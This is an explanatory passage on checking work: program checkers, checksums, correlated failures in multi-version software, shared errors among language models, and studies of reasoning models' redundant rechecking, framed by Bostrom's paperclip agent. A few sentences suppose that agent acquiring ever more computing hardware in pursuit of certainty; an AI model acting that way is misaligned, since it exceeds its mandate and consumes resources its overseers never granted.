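The test is an example of what Blum and Kannan (1995) call a program checker in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A checker tests a program's answer to one input, and it may run the program on other inputs to do so. With high probability, the checker must accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and reject the answer if that answer is wrong. Proving a whole program correct is often difficult, and passing ordinary tests doesn't guarantee that the next answer is right. A checker avoids both problems by judging only the answer the user needs.

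Blum and Kannan also require the checker's own work to take much less time than solving the problem. This rules out simply running a second copy of the program and makes it more likely that the checker uses a different method.

In one of their examples, a program decides whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the points of one would give the other. Suppose it answers "different" for the networks $G$ and $H$. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels at random, and runs the program on $G$ and the shuffled network. The program should answer "same" if the coin picked $G$ and "different" if it picked $H$. But if $G$ and $H$ really have the same structure, the shuffled network doesn't show which one the coin picked, so the program has a one-in-two chance of being wrong each time, and repeating the test soon exposes the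 error.

Checksums protect stored numbers in a similar way. Suppose the agent stores its count of 1,000,000 along with the remainder after division by 97, which is 27. When it reads the count back, it works out the remainder again and compares the two. If a fault flips one bit of the count, the count changes by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so the remainders won't match. A completely scrambled number has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing. With a 32-bit checksum, that chance is about one in four billion, and each extra checksum bit halves it.

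Remainders can check addition too. If the agent adds up the remainders of its 10,000 box numbers, the sum should also leave a remainder of 27 when divided by 97. This test will catch a slip in the main addition unless the slip changed the total by a multiple of 97. But if the camera missed a clip before the agent wrote down a box's number, the remainders will match even though the count is wrong.

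### What the logarithm means for the million clips

After one count of the million clips, the agent's doubt is 1 in 1,000, and each agreeing recount divides it by at least 1,000. If the agent wants its doubt to be no more than $\delta$, and all the counts agree, the number of counts it needs is at most about

$$n=\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log 1000}$$

Four counts are enough to reduce the chance of error to one in a trillion, and ten reduce it to one in $10^{30}$. At ten cents per recount, the nine recounts after the first cost 90 cents. The effort grows with the logarithm of the reliability the agent wants, as it does in von Neumann's bundles and Freivalds's test.

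This undercuts part of Bostrom's argument, because an AI with a fixed confidence target wouldn't need to keep building more computing hardware to reach it, even if the target were absurdly strict. But the formula doesn't determine which target is enough. An AI that simply maximises its chance of success has no target, and the low price may even make things worse in that case, because each further thousandfold improvement costs the same ten cents.

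These figures for repeated counts come from multiplying small probabilities together, which is valid only if the failures are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely. Von Neumann assumed independence for simplicity, and said it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another. Freivalds's test relies less on this assumption, because the agent makes the rounds independent by tossing new coins for each one. A lasting defect in the processor that runs the test could still make every round accept the same wrong product.

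## What does another check add if it shares the faults of the last?

If the paperclip agent's counting program counts two clips stuck together as one, every recount will give the same wrong total. A shared fault like this, a cause of error that affects several checks at once, sets a minimum chance of error that no number of recounts can reduce.

Say the first count of the million clips has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A tenth of that chance comes from a fault that every recount repeats, and each recount catches and repairs 90% of the other errors that remain. After $n$ recounts the chance of error is

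$$E_n=10^{-3}\left(0.1+0.9\times 0.1^{n}\right)$$

If a correct pile is worth 10,000 dollars, the recounts have these values:

| Recounts | Chance of error, per 10,000 | Value of the latest recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 1.9 | 8.10 dollars |
| 2 | 1.09 | 81 cents |
| 3 | 1.009 | 8 cents |
| No limit | 1 | – |

Together, all the recounts after the third can reduce the chance of error by less than one in a million, which is worth less than a cent. If each recount costs ten cents, the agent should stop after two.

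The shared fault does more damage to the agent's estimate of its own reliability. If the agent believed its counts were independent, then after three agreeing recounts it would put the chance of being wrong at one in a trillion. The real chance is about one in ten thousand, a hundred million times higher. The agent would also overlook the best use of its money, which is a check that exposes the stuck clips. That check would be worth up to a dollar.

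### How many independent checks are the recounts worth?

Statisticians have a formula for the value of repetition when the repeats resemble each other. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two checks, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then $n$ checks are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, this approaches a ceiling of $1/r$. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in competition mathematics, gives the example of $r=0.3$, where eight attempts count as 2.6. No number of attempts at that correlation would count as more than 3.3.

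*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that the formula comes from surveys, where people from one household tend to give similar answers. If each check is wrong with probability $p$, the share of wrong checks among $n$ independent ones has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. A correlation of $r$ between checks multiplies that variance by $1+(n-1)r$. The formula therefore measures how precisely a set of checks estimates an average, such as an error rate, not the chance that their verdict is wrong.

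With the clips, two fresh counts that share a tenth of their errors have a correlation of about 0.1, so any number of them is worth at most ten independent counts. Ten independent counts would all be wrong only about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, but the shared fault makes all the agent's counts wrong once in 10,000.

### When a mismatch means a bad recount

The table assumes that the agent repairs every error it catches, but a mismatch only tells it that at least one of the two counts is wrong. Let $u$ be the chance that the total contains an error which this recount exposes, and $e$ the chance that the recount makes a new error of its own. If both are small, the chance that a mismatch points to a bad total is about

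$$\frac{u}{u+e}$$

Suppose each recount has a 9 in 10,000 chance of making a new error, the same as the first count. For the first recount, $u$ is 8.1 in 10,000, so the total is wrong in about 47% of mismatches. Each later recount has a tenth as many errors left to find as the one before but is just as likely to make a new one, so the figure falls to about 8% on the second recount and below 1% on the third.

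If the agent always believed its newest count, its third recount would correct the totals for about 8 piles in a million and introduce errors in about 900. The more checks a total has passed, the more evidence the agent needs before changing it, unless the new check can find errors that the old ones could not.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers hoped to get such checks through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. The calculations behind it assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

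Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

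The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson initially examined each appeared in programs from both universities,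 so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Programs also counted as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed, and a voter might have detected that difference. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicted, but they did not claim it was useless.

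An explanation was already available. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, pointed out that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a random input is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

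If the programs failed independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The second term is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard. Keeping the programmers apart therefore isn't enough to make their programs fail independently.

Suppose 1 pile in 100 is so tangled that 10% of counting programs miscount it, and every program counts the other piles correctly. Each program then fails on 1 pile in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 1 pile in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

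The correlation is about 0.1, as it was for the recounts, but here there is no error floor. Even on a tangled pile, 90% of programs are right, so a vote among enough of them will almost always succeed. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule for yes-or-no questions. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances make each voter wrong more than half the time, leaving aside cases where each is right exactly half the time. Eckhardt and Lee had doubted that a single correlation figure could describe such cases.

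They had no field data on $\theta$, so they used invented distributions. In one, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. A vote would then need 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if programs failed independently. In another, some inputs caused most programs to fail, and the vote was most reliable with seven versions. Adding more made it less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on those inputs.

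Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI programmers. They used five coding systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought their own specification was not to blame.

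Voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a vote of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed about 0.3 times on average, assuming that it fails whenever two of its members do. Nearly all of the remaining failures were therefore due to shared faults.

### Second opinions from other language models

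An AI agent might ask a different language model to check its work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often such models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

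Some wrong answers look right to almost everyone, so models can be expected to share more errors than they would by choosing at random. Those shared errors still make a second opinion less useful. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A better checker may therefore find fewer of another strong model's mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

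Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the correlation formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 such items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. Kohli's model predicted that the majority would be right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same weaknesses but were independent.

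All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people and some items were ambiguous.

### Asking the same model again

Sampling one model repeatedly looks more promising because each answer involves fresh randomness, but the gains can level off while the chosen answer is still often wrong. The usual method, self-consistency, takes the most common answer. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The vote was nearly as accurate with 64 answers.

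This happened even though the answers to any given problem were almost independent of each other. They shared a fault because they came from the same model, whose most common answer was wrong on more than half the problems. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this loss of accuracy from voting in small models on hard science questions.

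Voting across repeated runs may also fail to help because a model gives the same answer each time. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how particular people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. The error rate for the worst-served group of voters was statistically the same after five runs as after one.

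*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning before answering makes repeated answers more alike. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Each answered every problem eight times in each mode, serving as its own control. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

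Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On that mathematics test, voting removed about a quarter of single-answer errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test clearly beat a plain vote.

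The agent could instead ask the model to inspect its earlier answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in the user's message. On average, 14 models without reasoning training recovered from an error 64.5% less often when it was in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models often had the knowledge to fix the error but didn't use it.

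Errors that models had actually made were harder to fix. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models missed most of these errors regardless of who appeared to have written them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models of the same family. The checker accepted wrong solutions more often when its own solutions were more like the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a checker in another family. Training can reduce the problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so.

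### Can the agent always invent a different check?

A defender of Bostrom's argument could reply that the error floor limits only an agent that repeats the same check. A superintelligence could keep devising new ones, such as weighing the pile and then scanning it with X-rays.

Even a cruder method lowers the minimum chance of error if it catches errors that the earlier methods missed. Suppose a scale raises a false alarm once in 100 weighings but reveals 90% of the errors caused by stuck clips. After three recounts, using the scale could reduce the chance of error from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. That reduction is worth about 90 cents, while all further recounts together are worth less than one cent.

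If the scale then disagrees with the count, the count is still right about 99 times in 100, so the agent shouldn't change the pile because of the weighing alone. But its doubt has risen about ninetyfold, and an inspection that settles the question is worth about 90 dollars. A ten-dollar inspection adds only about ten cents to the average cost of weighing, because the agent seldom needs it.

Two methods can even fail together less often than independent ones. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that people write by deliberately different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ describe how hard each input is for methods $A$ and $B$, the chance that both fail is

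$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B]=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The last term is negative if the piles that are hard to count by one method tend to be easy by the other. For example, tangled clips cause errors with a camera but not a scale, and clips of uneven thickness do the opposite.

Methods that merely look different may not have this property. *Model Capability Dominates* reports a failed attempt to make a model's errors less alike by telling each voter to use a different strategy, such as working backwards. Ron and colleagues tested programs written in different languages by different companies' models, and the programs still shared failures, often where the specification was ambiguous. An agent that invents all its own checks has a similar weakness, because it designs each one from its own reading of the order. If the customer didn't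 want plastic clips and the agent thinks they count, the camera, the scale and the X-ray machine can all confirm the wrong total. Asking the customer would be a better check than any of them.

New methods can't keep paying for themselves forever either if each has a minimum price, because together they can't remove more doubt than there is. If the remaining doubt is $d$, a correct pile is worth $V$ and each new method costs at least $c$, then at most $dV/c$ methods can pay for themselves. With a doubt of 1 in 10,000, a pile worth 10,000 dollars and a price of ten cents, the limit is ten methods. If each method removes 90% of the remaining doubt, only the first is worth buying, because the second would add nine cents of value and cost ten.

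If the scale reveals a kind of error that the agent had never considered, the agent should suspect that it has overlooked others, so $d$ goes up and the search can restart. But a coherent agent can't expect its doubt to rise on average, so it can't justify the next method by assuming that such surprises will keep coming.

Bostrom's single-minded agent, with no deadline and nothing to lose by continuing, could keep inventing methods as long as it saw any chance of finding an error it could fix. Its doubt might still never approach zero, because a fault in its understanding of the order or in the routine that compares results could affect every method. It would also struggle to measure how much of its doubt comes from such shared faults. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming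 independence where failures must be extremely rare. Even after a million tests without a joint failure, the joint failure rate could be as high as 3 in a million at 95% confidence.

Another check could spoil a good pile, which can give even this agent a reason to stop. That risk is also harder to judge for a new method. The agent can estimate the risk of recounting from its past recounts, but it would have to test a newly invented method on other clips before using it on the million.

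## Do reasoning language models check themselves too much?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If it redoes a sum, the recheck appears in the text, so anyone who can read the chain can count the checks and see their results. Researchers have done this for open models since late 2024, mostly on mathematics problems. Most of these researchers have concluded that the models check far more than they need to.

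A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. After it writes "Wait, let me check", the most likely continuation is a recheck. Models can learn such phrases from examples of long reasoning in their training data. They may also learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts with correct final answers more likely. This training reinforces every part of a successful attempt, including rechecks that changed nothing.

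To find out which source matters more, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 cases of reinforcement learning on models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. "Wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of those cases, and phrases such as "let me check" didn't take its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up the word when developers trained them on written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning can still amplify a phrase that a model already uses. One version of OLMo-3 went from about 5 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens to about 13.

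### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

The question of whether models check too much goes back to Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), who called the problem overthinking in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. When they asked the model QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3, it answered within 39 tokens and then wrote twelve more solutions. One checked the sum by subtraction, others converted the numbers to binary or Roman numerals, and several repeated earlier ones.

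Chen and colleagues then studied this model and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution already had it. They measured the waste by outcome efficiency, the average of $f/t$ over all responses. Here $t$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $f$ is the number of tokens up to its first correct answer, or 0 if it never gives one. For 2 + 3 the ratio is 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH-500, outcome efficiency was 52.3% for QwQ and 51.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

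The second solution often repeated the first one's method, so it could reveal a slip in applying it but would probably share any fault in the method itself. Both models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.0 on the two hardest.

### What the rechecks find

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at single steps instead of whole solutions. They used four sets of competition problems and collected responses from Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They split each response into steps at its line breaks and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label each step. A step counted as reflective only if it explicitly monitored, evaluated or revised the model's own reasoning.

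Reflective steps often made up close to a third or more of all steps. GPT-5 sorted them into rethinks, which change the approach to the problem, and rechecks, which test a result already reached. For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of reflections were rechecks.

A corrective recheck finds and repairs an error, while a confirmatory one leaves the result unchanged. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory. In one example, a model calculated how many of the first 2,003 whole numbers are divisible by 3, 23, 29 or 2,003. It reached 770, wrote that something seemed a bit high, rechecked every subtotal and got 770 again.

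All four models reflected most on MATH-500, which is easier than the study's AIME competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks also made up a larger share of reflections on the easier sets.

GPT-5's labels seem fairly reliable. A human expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert found 54 corrective and 428 confirmatory rechecks, so about 11% were corrective, almost the same share as GPT-5 found. This agreement matters because Kou and colleagues warn that automated judges can reverse the trends that human labellers find.

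However, GPT-5 was instructed to label a check "confirmatory" if it missed a real error or introduced a new one, as well as if the result was already correct, so the 85% to 95% figure doesn't mean that the models were right that often before they checked. The rate also depends on the sample. In a separate collection of about 10,000 rechecks that Long and colleagues built from older competition problems, about 30% were corrective.

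### Why other studies give different numbers

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five open models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. This measure leaves out checks made before that point and counts all later text, whether or not it is a check.

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern on problems about networks of points and links, such as finding the largest group of points that all link to each other. The models wrote little after reaching the right answer, scoring above 88% on a version of outcome efficiency that leaves out responses without a right answer. Most of the wasted checking therefore came before the right answer, and in most cases fewer than 30% of self-checks found a previous error.

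That ceiling is higher than the 5% to 15% in Long and colleagues' main analysis, perhaps because there were more errors to find. Most of the models solved fewer than half the problems when the network had more than 120 points. Zhang and colleagues also counted a check as effective if it correctly identified an error, while Long and colleagues required a repair.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. They took correct responses, cut the reasoning off after each step in turn, and forced the model to answer. They counted every step after the earliest cut that still gave a correct answer as redundant. By this measure, 61% to 93% of steps were redundant, and in six of eight combinations of model and test, the typical response needed only its first step.

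But a model that has to answer after one step may guess correctly, or solve the problem while writing the answer. The method also counts an early correct answer even if cutting the reasoning later would have led to wrong answers. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same shortened reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o mini, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%.

### The price of a repair

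Checking can be worthwhile even when it rarely leads to a correction. The first recount of the million paperclips was worth about a hundred times the effort it took, although it would rarely find an error. A recheck that repairs an error one time in ten could easily be worthwhile too, depending on how valuable the repair is and how much effort the check takes.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that when a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps led to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the original steps. Since 64% of the original steps were already correct, some corrections must have replaced a correct step.

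Long and colleagues' experiments can be used to estimate how many tokens a model uses on rechecks for each answer they correct. Whenever a model began a recheck, they inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking and that the model would go on to the next step. Averaged over five sets of problems, this saved Qwen3-8B about 1,300 tokens per problem and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The rechecks had therefore used about 93,000 tokens for each right answer they saved, as many as the model normally writes for eight problems. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figure was about 38,000 tokens.

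If a million tokens cost $10, either repair would cost less than a dollar. That may be too much for a practice exercise, but an agent with $10,000 worth of paperclips should pay it. These estimates are rough because small differences in accuracy are partly due to chance.

### Which checks can a model skip?

Suppressing every recheck removes the useful ones along with the useless ones. Long and colleagues' main method tries to tell them apart using past rechecks. A small program detects the start of a recheck and finds the 30 most similar cases in the collection. If more than 80% of those were needless, it inserts the sentence that ends the check. When the researchers inserted only "No need to check", the model sometimes started checking again.

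Long and colleagues' selective method saved 8% to 9% of tokens on average, and at most 16.8%. Its average accuracy was about half a point higher than normal for two models and 0.9 points lower for the third. In their summary, they credit the method with saving up to 20.3%, but in their detailed results that figure comes from suppressing every recheck, for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

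On the 2025 AIME problems, the selective method lowered accuracy by about 2.9 points for two of the three models. The set has only 30 problems, so the loss amounts to about one problem. Still, it suggests that experience with older problems may not show which checks matter on new ones.

Stopping a model as soon as it has an answer lowers accuracy more. Long and colleagues quote a result from *First Try Matters* (2025), in which cutting Qwen3-8B's reasoning after its first candidate answer saved 30% of tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The checks after the first answer used about 119,000 tokens for each extra right answer, close to the figure for rechecks within the reasoning.

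Min and colleagues compared several ways to stop reasoning early. Their own method waits until a step closely resembles the one before it, a sign that the reasoning has stopped making progress. It then prompts the model for a trial answer and normally stops only if the model is very confident and gives the same answer at the next such point. Across five models, it cut token use by 26.2% without lowering average accuracy. The table shows some results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, averaged over five sets of problems.

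| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | – | 81.7% |
| Stop when steps repeat and the answer is stable | 28.2% | 82.5% |
| Stop when a trial answer is confident enough | 22.4% | 81.3% |
| Ask for reasoning within a word limit | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| Stop when successive trial answers agree | 90.9% | 23.2% |

The last row shows why it can be risky for an agent to stop as soon as two results agree. Trial answers from the same half-finished reasoning probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. In the paperclip example, agreement between recounts was much stronger evidence because each count was complete and its errors were independent of those in the other counts.

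Developers can also train a model to check less. *ENTRA* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2026) rewarded two Qwen3 models for writing less repetitive text, which shortened their responses by 37% to 53% with no loss of accuracy. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) penalised only the text a model wrote after its answer had become stable. The responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 52.8% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 16.3%.

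Part of that gain may have come from avoiding the length limit. Chang and colleagues had found that when the original model ran out of its 8,192 tokens, 23.2% of the unfinished responses already contained the right answer. On average, about 61% of the text in those responses came after the right answer, because the model kept checking instead of submitting it.

Extra checking by a language model also carries the risk $s$ of spoiling a correct result. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested prompts that told a model to reflect on its answers to general-knowledge questions. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of the model's sampled answers were wrong, but it often did harm when at least half were right. The risk therefore matters most when the first answer is likely to be right.

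### Doubt or habit?

Long and colleagues describe rechecking as a sign of the model's uncertainty. If they are right, a model that checks constantly has a lot of self-doubt. But "let me check" may instead be a habit from training, and so a poor indicator of how likely the model is to be wrong.

Some evidence supports the idea that models check repeatedly because they doubt themselves. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models change their line of thought more often on harder problems and in responses that turn out to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that "wait" and "but" tend to appear where the model's probabilities for the next token are unusually spread out. This is weaker evidence, because a model can be unsure which word to write next without being unsure of its answer.

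A model can also use the same word for different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability a model assigned to its answer as it reasoned, and found that many uses of "wait" came near a sudden jump in that probability. The word usually introduced a change or extension of the reasoning before the jump, and tended to introduce a recheck or restatement after it. A keyword search for reflection, like the one for "Wait" and "But" in *The First Impression Problem* (2025), would count both uses together.

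Kou and colleagues devised a more direct test. They gave a model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. Let $H$ be how often it did so after an error and $F$ how often it did so without one. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. If the word appeared equally often with and without errors, $d'$ would be zero. A lower $c$ means that the word appears more readily in general. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 had a higher $d'$ and a lower $c$, so its "wait" had become a better sign of an error and also easier to set off.

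One reason to think that models check out of habit is that they reflect more on easier problems, where they are less likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues, Long and colleagues and *First Try Matters* all found this pattern. It could be partly reasonable, since a short calculation takes few tokens to repeat. But repeating it is also less likely to reveal an error, and an agent that checked in proportion to its self-doubt would be expected to check more on harder problems.

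Chang and colleagues also found that how much the model checked after reaching an answer hardly depended on whether the answer was right. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the text after the first stable answer made up 39.8% of the reasoning when the final answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. In a separate test on MATH-500, the model's final answer matched its first one in 95.78% of cases. Doubt could still be a reason for the checking, because such a small model may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Its doubts would then not be a useful guide to when to check.

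In Long and colleagues' experiments, the inserted sentence often ended a recheck without giving any evidence that the result was correct, which suggests the same conclusion. An agent with good reason to doubt a result shouldn't stop doubting it because of an unsupported assurance, although a language model may treat its own earlier text as evidence.

Zhai and colleagues blame the rewards used in training for repeated checking. They prove that if the reward depends only on the final answer and ignores length, no finite average stopping time is optimal. As in Bostrom's argument about the paperclip AI, there is never a reason to stop when more thinking might help and isn't penalized. They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each step, so that endless checking lowers the total reward.

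However, the theorem concerns an ideal policy, and real training often stops far short of one. In Kou and colleagues' 17 cases, reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy but produced almost none of the usual checking phrases. Rewards that ignore length may allow a checking habit to grow, but something else usually has to start it.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two. A model learns from its training data to use checking phrases often, and signs of trouble make it use them somewhat more. Frequent rechecking is therefore weak evidence that a model has much self-doubt.

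Even when a check responds to a real error, the error may remain. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed very few of the errors in models' reasoning. In later solutions within a response, models reflected less often, more often left their reflection unfinished, and caught mainly superficial errors. A model that has to limit its checking should therefore do most of it in its first solution.

### Larger and newer models

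Researchers can count rechecks only when they can read a model's full reasoning, so these studies relied on open models, most of them with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main exception is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Size alone evidently didn't prevent overthinking in these models. DeepSeek-R1's outcome efficiency on MATH-500 was about the same as that of QwQ, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. By Zhai and colleagues' measure, 69% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on those problems were redundant, compared with 91% for a later version of QwQ.

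These percentages can't be assumed to hold for the leading closed models of late 2026, because the amount of checking depends heavily on training. Cai and colleagues and Chang and colleagues show that developers can greatly reduce it. The newer open model Qwen3.8-27B writes "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.93 times for Qwen3-8B, and solves 96.4% of MATH-500. It may recheck less, or it may just use other words when it rechecks. One model in Kou and colleagues' study seldom wrote "wait" and opened many of its sentences with "but" or "perhaps".

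The type of task may matter as much as the model. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) notes that earlier research on overthinking dealt mostly with science and especially mathematics. Even the graph problems gave a different pattern, with little text after the right answer.

For a model that can run programs, writing and running code is also a better option than rechecking its own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for the smallest total length of links needed to connect every point in networks of 81 to 120 points. Its most common answer was right 94.7% of the time when it wrote and ran code, but never when it reasoned in words.
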